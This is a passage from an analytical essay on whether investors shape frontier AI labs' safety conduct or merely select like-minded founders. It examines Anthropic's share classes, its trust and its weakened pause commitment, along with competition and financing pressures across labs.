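The market is now stable, meaning no lab and investor would both prefer each other to their current partners. Birch's founder would still prefer Vera, but Vera won't give up Alder for her. Everyone else has their first choice. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that this procedure always ends in a stable match when each side can rank the other.

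More worried investors now have more careful labs. The correlation is perfect, and each extra point of investor concern goes with 0.75 points of safety conduct. An observer who mistook this correlation for investor influence would predict that replacing Gil with Vera would raise Cedar's conduct from 2 to 8. In fact it would stay at 2, because Cedar's founder has already decided how careful to be.

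The example assumes that Gil actively wants a fast, careless lab. Real growth-focused investors seem less choosy, judging by Safe Superintelligence. If Max and Gil instead care only about profit and both expect Cedar to earn the most, Max outbids Gil for Cedar, and Gil has to settle for Birch. Vera and Alder still choose each other. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.5 but doesn't disappear, even though only one investor now cares about safety and influence is still zero. A few worried investors who find a few worried founders can therefore create a visible pattern across a small industry. Real investors may also influence labs, and the economist Morten Sørensen has built a statistical model of venture capital to separate influence from selection.

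### Did founders adopt the views that funders wanted?

The main objection to the argument from timing is that founders know who might fund them long before they raise any money. They may express concern about AI to attract investors who worry about it, or come to feel that concern by spending years among such investors. Changing one's conduct to please investors before they ask is called anticipatory adjustment, and founders' views could change in the same way.

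Both founding stories give this objection some support. Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy while he shared a house with Karnofsky, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an essay critical of the company. Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, later invested in Anthropic. Legg's 2009 post was partly about how a safety organisation should spend its money, and he went on to found the kind of company he thought such an organisation should back. Hassabis's chess talk was part of a pitch that he spent a year tailoring to one rich man.

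But flattery doesn't explain the details well. Hassabis was courting an investor who feared that AI would come too slowly, and his co-founder's prediction that it would arrive before anyone could make it safe was not an obvious selling point. Legg kept talking about the dangers after Thiel had invested. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* mentions a candid interview in 2011, a year after the company began. Amodei had less need to flatter safety-motivated investors if Tallinn is right that he could have raised the money elsewhere. He also gave up a senior job at a leading lab, which he was unlikely to do just to appear concerned about safety, although his personal quarrels gave him other reasons to leave.

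This reply works better against the idea that the founders were pretending than against the idea that their surroundings shaped them. Years of conversation with Karnofsky may well have affected what Amodei believed. That still counts as selection by the definitions used here, because Amodei held these views before anyone invested in Anthropic and would have held them whoever invested in 2021. But if those conversations did shape his views, funders can affect labs by supporting a community that later produces founders, even if their investments in the labs change nothing.

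### What should happen when the investors change

If selection explains the differences between labs, a lab's conduct should stay about the same when its investors change, as long as its founders stay and its competitors don't force a change. Anthropic's investors began to change early. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led its second round about a year after the first, when the company had around 40 people, and Tallinn took part again, according to Anthropic. Google, Amazon and the growth funds followed. On the selection view, these changes should not have made Anthropic less careful, so its weaker promise to pause must have another cause, such as competition. Likewise, Google's 2014 buyout of Thiel and the other early investors in DeepMind should not, by itself, have changed how careful DeepMind was.

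If investors choose founders who already agree with them, a lab's conduct should change when its founders leave, even if the shareholders stay the same. Founders should also take their habits to their next company. If Sutskever's concern about safety is genuine, Safe Superintelligence should therefore turn out to be careful despite its ordinary venture backing.

Steady conduct would be only moderate evidence for selection, however. Founders usually choose their later investors too, and may keep choosing people who leave them alone. An early investor could also have changed a lab in ways that last after they sell their shares. A better test would be a change of investors that the founders did not choose. If a lab became much less careful soon after such a change, while its founders stayed and competition had not increased, that would be strong evidence against the selection view.

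## The case that investors change what a lab does

On the influence view, a lab's behaviour can change when its investors change, even if its founder's beliefs stay the same. Cautious investors get labs to run tests and accept delays they would otherwise have avoided, while growth-focused investors get labs to release models sooner than their founders would like. This view is compatible with Amodei and Legg having worried about AI before they raised any money. The two sides disagree about what such founders do once caution starts to cost the lab money.

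Tallinn hoped his money would displace investors who didn't care about safety. He also wanted to "have a voice in a company", as he told the physicist Steve Hsu in a 2024 interview. His voice could change what a lab does only if the founders listened, but displacement could work even if he said nothing, because a growth-focused investor who was kept out can't press for an early release.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors of OpenAI, make a pessimistic version of this argument in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024). They conclude that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They chose OpenAI as the most favourable case because its nonprofit stayed in charge of the profit-making arm so that the need for money would not override the mission. If that structure could not withstand the pressure, a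 lab with an ordinary structure has less chance of doing so.

Toner and McCauley saw OpenAI from the inside, but they had lost a bitter fight with its chief executive. The phrase "profit incentives" also covers more than pressure from investors. Employees who own shares gain from growth, and a chief executive may want to beat a rival regardless of who funds him. Toner and McCauley's testimony supports the influence view only as far as the pressure came from investors, so it matters how investors could apply it.

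### Votes, vetoes and the chief executive

An investor with enough votes can elect directors who will delay a release until outside tests are finished, or directors who will push to release sooner. This power shrinks as a lab grows. When Hsu interviewed him again in 2026, Tallinn said that Anthropic's board had expanded until each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that the company moved so fast that he found it hard to follow from out of town.

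Electing directors is a slow way to change a particular decision. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis points out that Anthropic's trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors it elects, so trustees who disagree with them have to go through the effort of removing them. An investor with votes faces the same problem. Some companies elect only a third of the board each year, so even an investor who won every vote would need two annual elections to replace a majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic plans to adopt such a board after most of its founders have gone.

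The law also affects how much directors must listen to investors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission and the people their company affects. OpenAI's charter also requires the board to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. These rules weaken growth-focused investors and give cautious ones some limited power, since a shareholder with 2 percent of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue the board for neglecting the mission. But courts have decided very few such cases, and a mission as broad as benefiting humanity leaves directors a lot of discretion.

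Company filings usually show who holds the votes and board seats but seldom record what anyone said in the boardroom, so an outsider can document an investor's power much more easily than the investor's use of it.

Investors can also write vetoes into their contracts. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them block certain actions by the company, such as selling itself, rewriting its charter or issuing shares that rank above theirs. These vetoes don't normally cover product decisions, so an investor couldn't use one to stop the release of a model. But if the lab needed her consent for a new funding round, she could ask for a promise about testing in return. The veto gives her no leverage when the lab doesn't need her consent for anything, and it usually ends when the company goes public and her preferred shares become ordinary ones. Outsiders can read the charter, but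 they may find no record of an investor privately threatening to withhold consent.

The most drastic step is to replace the chief executive. Directors rarely have to do this, because a chief executive who knows they could dismiss her has a reason to keep them content. It fails if the founders control the board or if the company can't manage without the person it has dismissed. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was running the company again by the time *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described the episode. A dismissal is hard to hide, but the reasons often stay obscure. OpenAI's board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

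### Money that has not arrived yet

An investor can promise money in instalments and make each one depend on something the lab does first. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a company that deals in private firms' shares, puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, including instalments tied to milestones, though confirming this would require seeing the contract.

When an investor pays in instalments tied to milestones, the effect on safety depends on the milestone. A revenue target encourages the lab to release a model early, whereas a requirement that outsiders test the model first encourages it to wait. Either way, the investor loses this influence after paying the last instalment, and a lab can sometimes technically meet a condition with a hurried test. If conditions matter, releases or tests should cluster just before the deadlines, which an outsider could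 check if the contract became public.

Because labs raise money in stages, investors can influence them without any written condition. When a lab has eight months of cash left, others judge it partly by whether its existing investors are willing to invest again. Those investors can use this leverage to ask for caution or for speed. But a threat not to invest again is weak if the lab has plenty of cash or other willing investors.

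Anthropic's finances in 2026 show how a lab can be independent of investors in the short run and dependent on them later. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts the total it had raised at about $141 billion, so it still had most of its investors' money. Its cash and short-term investments were nearly twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay for purchases and leases over the next 12 months, so it could risk displeasing an investor in the short run.

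But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is nearly seven times its cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers pay by usage while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so the company warned investors that disappointing growth could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. A long pause in releases might slow growth enough to cause these problems. Lenders and suppliers, as well as shareholders, would then put pressure on the company, whatever their views on AI safety.

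Staged financing leaves more evidence than most other ways investors can influence a lab, because funding rounds have dates and prices. An outsider can check whether a lab releases more models, or tests them for less time, when it is about to raise money. However, a lab may also wait to raise money until it has a good model to show.

### Advice and introductions

An investor without formal power can still recommend a head of safety, introduce the lab to outside testers, or talk a founder through a hard decision. Tallinn tried to influence Anthropic through people, and wanted a researcher on its board. Semafor identified the researcher as Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy.

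An investor's voice can influence a lab only if the founder is willing to listen. In 2024, Hsu asked Tallinn whether he visited Anthropic to yell at Amodei and tell him to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try because it "wouldn't work", so he saw his voice as a way to adjust the company's course rather than halt it.

Tallinn also told Hsu that he always remained a small investor so that his money would not speed the labs up. A small stake does less to accelerate a lab, but it also displaces less money from investors who don't care about safety and gives the founders less reason to return his calls. Growth-focused investors don't face this trade-off, since a bigger stake increases their return and gives founders more reason to listen to them.

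Advice leaves the weakest record. A hire or a new testing contract may be visible, but usually only the people in the conversation know who suggested it. The investor and the founder would each like credit for the lab's caution, so both have reasons to exaggerate their roles. Tallinn is more believable when he plays down his role. In 2026, he answered "not directly" when Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time.

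### A model of one delayed release

A small model makes it easier to see when these levers would change a decision. It is constructed for illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real lab. Founders are deciding whether to delay a release by a month for extra testing. Let s be the value they put on the testing, L the fall in the next round's price that the delay would cause, and w the weight they give to that fall. They delay if

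s > w × L.

Selection means that labs differ in s before the money comes. Influence means that investors alter L or w.

When w = 1, founders with s = 4 delay the release if their investors are patient and L = 3, because 4 is more than 3. The same founders release on time if their investors are impatient and L = 6. They value testing equally in both cases, so the investors' influence explains the whole difference.

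If L is 5, founders with s = 4 release on time and founders with s = 6 delay. Both have the same investor, so the difference between them is due entirely to selection.

Investors change the decision only for founders who are close to the threshold for delaying. If L can be either 3 or 6, a founder with s = 9 delays in both cases and a founder with s = 1 never does. Only founders with s above 3 and no higher than 6 delay when L is 3 but not when it is 6.

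This is a problem for safety-motivated investors who look for the most careful founders. Suppose such an investor, with L = 3, backs founders with s = 6, while founders with s = 4 take money from a growth-focused investor with L = 5. The first lab delays and the second doesn't. But the safety-motivated investor didn't cause the first lab's delay, because it would have delayed with the growth-focused investor too, since 6 is more than 5. If she had backed the second lab instead, it would have delayed, since 4 is more than 3.

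An investor can alter L in several ways, such as promising to pay the same price after a delay or reassuring other investors that the delay was sensible. A lower price may also matter less than founders fear. If a delay had cut Anthropic's value before the new cash by a tenth in its May 2026 round, the buyers would have received 7.4 percent of the company instead of 6.7 percent. Giving up another 0.7 percent is a modest sacrifice for a month of testing, though employees' shares would also have lost a tenth of their value, and a younger lab might have found no buyers.

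L can even be negative. Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring of 2026, yet its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Revenue growth probably explains most of the rise, but investors may also have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the model was. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might mark down the stock because a public benefit corporation has to consider more than profit. Anthropic went on to sell its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Investors may still have applied a discount, but it wasn't big enough to make caution look ruinous.

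The weight w tends to rise when growth investors join the board, when staff own a lot of shares, or when cash runs short. A large investment without voting rights can lower w. If w falls to 0.5, founders with s = 4 will delay even when L = 6, because the weighted loss is only 3. Money from growth-focused investors could therefore make a lab more careful for a while by easing its need for cash.

Amodei made much the same argument when Anthropic went public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that the stronger financial position had strengthened the company's resolve, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". In the model's terms, he was claiming that the listing had lowered w. The $895 billion of commitments tend to raise w, and his promise doesn't show how the company will behave.

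### Adjusting before anyone asks

An investor may not need to use any of these powers to change what a lab does. If a founder knows that her investors expect rapid growth, she may plan a short testing period from the start without being asked. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in politics, where officials adjust what they do to what they expect a more powerful person to accept. Anticipation can also make a lab more careful, for example if a founder orders an outside evaluation because she knows that a cautious investor will ask about it at the next meeting.

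Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that, until recently, a lab with a capable model had to release it as quickly as possible to build up its revenue and investment, and that AI companies "don't really have much free will". He did not mention any investor demanding a release. He called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to the idea that labs won't restrain themselves, so he didn't think the pressure to release quickly was irresistible.

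*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's weakened promise to pause, applies the idea to share prices. It cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that the company's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 to $450 billion in 2030. Investors who bought at that valuation were in effect paying for years of growth that a pause would interrupt. The essay infers that Anthropic dropped its promise because it could not keep it while the investors behind $30 billion of new funding expected growth. This mechanism is plausible, but although the arithmetic shows that a pause would be costly, it doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the promise because of that cost.

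Anthropic's prospectus is another hint that investors influence the company. thezvi thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it was telling investors what it thought they wanted to hear. But the prospectus also included warnings about existential risks, and a company can soften its language for investors without testing its models any less.

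Anticipatory adjustment is the hardest form of investor influence to observe because it prevents the events that normally leave a record. A director's objection may appear in the minutes, and a decision to cancel a delay may appear in emails, but if a founder never considers the delay, there is no decision to record. She may not notice that she has adjusted, and if she does, she has little reason to admit it.

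An investor also influences a lab's conduct only if the lab would have behaved differently under another investor. If every investor able to supply billions of dollars expected the same growth, a founder would adjust in the same way whoever invested, so the need for capital would shape her lab rather than the choice of investor. Tallinn's remark has a similar ambiguity because he mentioned revenue and investment together. A lab that hurries to win customers is responding to competition, and might hurry just as much if Tallinn owned all of it.

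### Could anything count against unseen influence?

A theory that investors influence labs without leaving evidence risks fitting anything a lab does, so that no conduct could count against it. Someone who holds it can say that growth-focused investors hurried a careless lab and that cautious investors restrained a careful one. If a lab is careful despite having growth-focused investors, they can say those investors didn't press hard enough.

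Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's promise to pause with the company's valuation over time. The promise existed at $4 billion, remained at $183 billion in September 2025, and was gone at $380 billion. The piece explicitly declines to say that one caused the other, because nobody outside the company can see the decision. That caution is right, since Anthropic's valuation rose for years and any late change would have coincided with a high valuation. Its competitors also became stronger in those years, which could explain the change equally well.

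Proponents of anticipatory adjustment can answer the objection by stating their predictions in advance. If founders are adjusting to investors, their private planning documents should mention the next funding round when they discuss release dates. Testing periods should get shorter as cash runs low and longer after a lab has raised a lot of money. Founders who value testing about as much as they fear a lower valuation should adjust the most. If a lab's documents became public, for instance through a lawsuit, and none of these patterns appeared, that would be strong evidence against the theory for that lab. If the patterns did appear, the founders might still have been worried about customers rather than investors, so a change of investors is more informative than a period when the investors stay the same.

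### What should happen if investors have influence

If investors influence how safely a lab behaves, its conduct should shift after its investors change, or after the same investors gain or lose power, even if its founders stay and competition is no fiercer. If a cautious investor sells her shares to a growth fund, the lab should spend less time on testing or delay fewer releases. If a growth fund loses its board seats, the lab should become more careful, unless it still needs that fund's money. The shift should be largest where the founders were undecided, and a very determined founder might not change at all.

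Some of the shift could come early, because founders usually know about a sale or a listing months ahead and may adjust as soon as they expect it. A comparison of Anthropic's conduct just before and just after its shares began trading in November 2026 could therefore miss much of the effect, since the company had filed its first draft papers by June. Ownership will also keep changing after the listing. Most existing holders had to agree not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and larger holders for up to a year, with some exceptions. If investors influence conduct, Anthropic's testing and release decisions should start to change as early backers sell to people who bought the shares for their return. The change should be smaller than at an ordinary company, because the new owners cannot outvote the founders.

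## The case that founders and competition decide, and who holds the votes

The selection and influence explanations both give investors a large role in how safely labs behave. A more sceptical view is that investors of any kind matter little, because founders keep enough control to ignore them and competition determines how cautious a lab can be. On this view, Anthropic would have faced much the same choices in 2026 whether Tallinn or a growth fund had led its first round.

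Competition affects all the leading labs, so it can explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause. It can't easily explain why Anthropic gets a C+ for safety and xAI an F, but a difference between their founders could. Even if safety-motivated investors picked the more careful founders, founders and competition could still decide how safely labs behave, as long as the money didn't change what those founders did.

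The claim about control is the easiest to check, because companies must disclose who votes on what before they sell shares to the public.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, which the company amended before listing in November, creates five classes of common stock. The table is based on accounts by Financial Express and Lichtenberg.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
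|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers, founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
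| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers proposals put to all shareholders and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

The founders need the Class F share because they own so little of the company. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives a Reuters calculation that the seven together own about 10 percent. Amazon and Google do not vote, so the founders' share of the votes is larger than their share of the company even without Class F. Each founder has about 3.2 percent of the Class A stock after the offering, according to Financial Express, so without Class F the seven could cast about 22 percent of the votes and the other holders could outvote them. With Class F, they can cast about 61 percent if they all vote their own shares the same way.

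Class F's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 percent however many new shares the company sells, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and Dario Amodei cannot decide alone. If the founders don't reach a majority, Class F's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. The arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days.

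Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, yet they have less say in an ordinary vote than someone with a single Class A share. The legal exceptions are narrow. For example, Delaware law generally gives a class of shares a vote on a charter change that would specifically harm that class. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they would become Class A shares, which the buyer could vote within the same 49.9 percent limit.

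These documents strongly support the claim that founders now control Anthropic's shareholder votes, but give much less support to the claim that they always have. The Class F share was the first extra voting power Anthropic's leaders had, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It cannot explain how the company behaved in its first five years.

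Investors had some formal power in those years. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board just before the listing. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the trust had the right to elect four directors, and holders of voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of the charter, matters on a confidential list needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61 percent of the board, meaning five of the seven directors. Razavi could not block those matters alone, but her objection raised the number of votes the others needed. After the listing, Class A and Class F holders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders can fill all three seats.

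Investors also helped to hand over this control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve it. They may have had little choice, if the founders already had more bargaining power, or they may have expected to profit. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can more easily insist on extra votes, so Ritter's figures don't show that founder control caused the higher returns. But they make it less surprising that investors who care only about returns would agree to founder control.

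### The trust, and who can overrule it

The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, so neither the public nor the founders can choose a majority of the board in an ordinary vote. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the four seats has additional approval requirements, which makes the trust's majority less secure than it looks. The trustees also can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do it.

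Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped select the first ones, a choice that the law scholar Kevin Frazier, in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". By late October the trust had an empty seat and four members: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, and thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

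Two episodes in 2026 raise doubts about how independent and active the trust is. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had joined the trust. In August he left to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no shares, but the prospect of a senior job could also make a trustee reluctant to oppose management. And when Jay Kreps left the board in May, the trust did not promptly fill his seat. According to loops, the seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. During those months, the trust's directors made up only half the board, although the trust was entitled to a majority.

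Since Anthropic created the trust in 2023, people have disputed whether investors can overrule it. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that, as a failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the designers thought commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. They did not give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the threshold easily.

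The objection was reasonable while the threshold for changing the trust was secret, but it looks weaker if the figure since reported is right. Longterm Wiki's entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which an AI model checked against its source, says the threshold rose to 85 percent of voting power in November 2025. Anyone with more than 15 percent could then block a change. The seven founders held about a quarter of the Class A stock just before the offering, so if the old rule counted roughly the same shares, investors could not have changed the trust without the support of at least some founders.

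The new rules seem to move this power from stockholders in general towards the people who run the company. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees presumably do their part through their Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters. Anthropic allots these almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees pledge to charity. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Public shareholders can't force such a change alone.

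The staff might therefore decide a serious conflict between the founders and the trust. Employees who have promised shares to charity may care more than most about the company's mission, but they wouldn't necessarily side with the trustees. Most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman against his board in 2023.

Sharma explains that outside shareholders who think someone is breaking the trust's rules can go to court to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold, alone or as a group, at least 10 percent of the relevant votes. They must have held that much continuously for a year and must keep it until the case ends. The percentage excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. If the remaining votes are roughly the Class A shares, 10 percent is about 740 million shares, which would cost some $60 billion at the offer price. People who first bought in the offering cannot qualify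 before November 2027. Amazon and Google, the investors rich enough to reach 10 percent alone, hold mostly non-voting shares, which probably don't count.

Even a group that met the threshold could only make the trust follow its own rules, not override the trustees' judgment. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement separately. A small safety-motivated investor like Tallinn therefore depends on them to enforce it, although shareholders who meet the much lower threshold can still sue over neglect of the company's public benefit mission.

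### Who can stop a release

Votes for directors matter to safety only if directors have a say over what the company releases. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that would help attackers. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment and release plans are adequate. A board committee helps oversee safety. Its two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills.

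Outside investors have no formal role in this process, and even the board's role is limited. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The directors could still overrule Amodei, since they can replace him, but they would have to learn of the problem and be willing to act against him.

So in practice, a founder makes most release decisions. This is good evidence that founders matter, but it doesn't show what Amodei considers when he decides. He may think about the share price even though no shareholder can give him an order.

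### Control at the other labs

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. The company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of it. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release.

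The foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic. But the foundation also owns shares in OpenAI, so it gains when the company does, whereas the trust has no significant financial stake. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which should help him to say no.

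Google DeepMind has had no outside shareholders of its own since Google bought it in 2014. Its founders run it, but they answer to Google's parent company, Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes. Hassabis therefore has less formal independence than Amodei, because Alphabet could overrule him if he wanted to delay a model.

Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each have more control over their companies than any single founder has at Anthropic. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which gave him shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15 percent of it, according to Weinberg and Pau. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's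 safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. This example concerns social media rather than frontier AI, but it shows that a founder with such control can ignore shareholders on a safety question for years, at some eventual cost to those shareholders.

Outside investors can't elect most of the directors at any of these five labs against the wishes of the founders, the parent company or the body in charge. The labs' safety grades still range from C+ to F, so the differences can't come from whether investors hold a majority of the votes. Differences in the founders, and in who can check them, fit the grades better, since the two labs where one founder holds most of the power have the lowest grades. This comparison is weak because it covers only five labs, the grades already include points for governance, and founders helped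 to choose the limits on their own power. It also concerns formal control in late 2026, while the habits behind the grades may go back many years.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise to pause

The best evidence that competition decides how safely labs behave is the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it made the change to avoid slowing development.

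The case for the change is that a pause by one company may do little for safety if less careful companies carry on. The cautious lab would lose its place at the frontier and its ability to study the most dangerous models and influence the rest of the industry. Under the policy's approval process, which reflects part of this reasoning, Anthropic may argue that a model adds relatively little risk because other companies' systems already pose the same dangers. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on this argument, Sharma explains, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's Risk Report.

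That requirement is a real safeguard because it brings in people with less to gain from the release. But the argument itself can justify almost anything when several labs use it. If Anthropic proceeds because OpenAI's models are already dangerous, and OpenAI proceeds because Anthropic's are, neither has a reason to stop, although both might be safer if they stopped together. Sharma also asks who would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, and whether the arrangements would survive the financial pressure of a delay. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* attributes the change to that pressure.

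The prospectus takes the same position as the policy. According to thezvi, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down alone, so the rest of what Amodei called for in September depends on the whole industry. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence for competition than it first appears. Anthropic could be expected to say the same thing if competitors had forced it to retreat or if it wanted to reassure people deciding whether to buy shares. The similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are better evidence.

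Competition also doesn't rule out all restraint. Besides holding back Mythos, Anthropic has chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it can use the computing power for research and safety, according to prospectus passages quoted in The Straits Times. That choice may have cost it little, since a company short of computing power also has commercial reasons to leave some markets to others. Still, Anthropic has given up some sales on its own, and has declined only to promise that it will stop developing more powerful models while its rivals continue.

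### Money without votes

The main objection to the argument from votes is that a founder who can't be outvoted can still run out of money. Class F makes it easier for Anthropic's founders to raise more, because they can sell any number of new shares without losing control, but investors can still decline to buy them. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal, so it can't yet count on profits to pay for its plans. Amodei has said he would like to borrow at some point and hopes for an investment-grade credit rating, according to Khaleej Times. thezvi puts the rating of Anthropic's bonds one notch below investment grade. Lenders also have no votes, but they can charge higher interest or refuse to lend.

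Amazon and Google also have leverage over Anthropic through its cloud contracts, apart from their shares. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $111 billion for Google's cloud computing and $110 billion for Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A long pause would leave it paying its two largest partners for computers it might not need.

Sharma proposes that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before each launch. If the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes over 12 months falls due evenly, it would have to pay about $17 billion during those 90 days, or 13 percent of its cash and short-term investments. It would also lose sales, but it would not need an investor to rescue it. The need for another funding round is therefore a stronger argument about pauses of many months than about a few extra weeks of testing.

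This argument is also mainly about the need for capital, which puts pressure on a lab no matter who invests. An investor who promised in advance to keep funding the company through a pause would be an exception, and would have influence even without votes. But few safety-motivated investors could promise enough money to matter to a company with costs this large.

Investors also pay for much of the competition. SpaceX, xAI's owner, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and OpenAI was still raising billions in November. Such money can affect even a lab that never receives it. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and will pause for three months if it can stay ahead. It pauses and keeps a one-month lead. Now suppose investors give the rival enough money to cut the original lead to one month. The same pause would leave the lab two months behind, so it doesn't pause,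 even though its founders and its own investors are the same and nobody has asked it to hurry.

If nobody else would have supplied the same money, the rival's investors caused the competition, though an observer who looked only inside that lab would conclude that competition, not investors, decided the matter. So even if the objection is right, investors could greatly affect the industry's pace while having little effect on how one lab behaves compared with another.

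Some investors now back competing labs. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, holds a large stake in Anthropic, and bought more shares when Anthropic went public. It gains if either lab does well, so it has less reason than an investor in only one of them to want that lab to win by rushing. Alphabet can act on that interest directly at DeepMind, but it has no general vote at Anthropic.

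## What happened when investors and funders pressed a lab

Outside investors cannot outvote the people who control the leading labs, but some have tried to change a lab's behavior in other ways. Eight episodes between 2014 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine. In some of them, a funder got what it asked for, but the lab may have done the same thing without the request.

Process tracing is a way to study a single event when there is nothing similar to compare it with. The researcher follows one decision step by step and looks for evidence of each step. To study an investor's request, she asks what the lab wanted beforehand, who asked for what, and how they pressed for it, such as through a vote, a threat to withhold money or a private conversation. Then she asks what changed and what else could explain the change.

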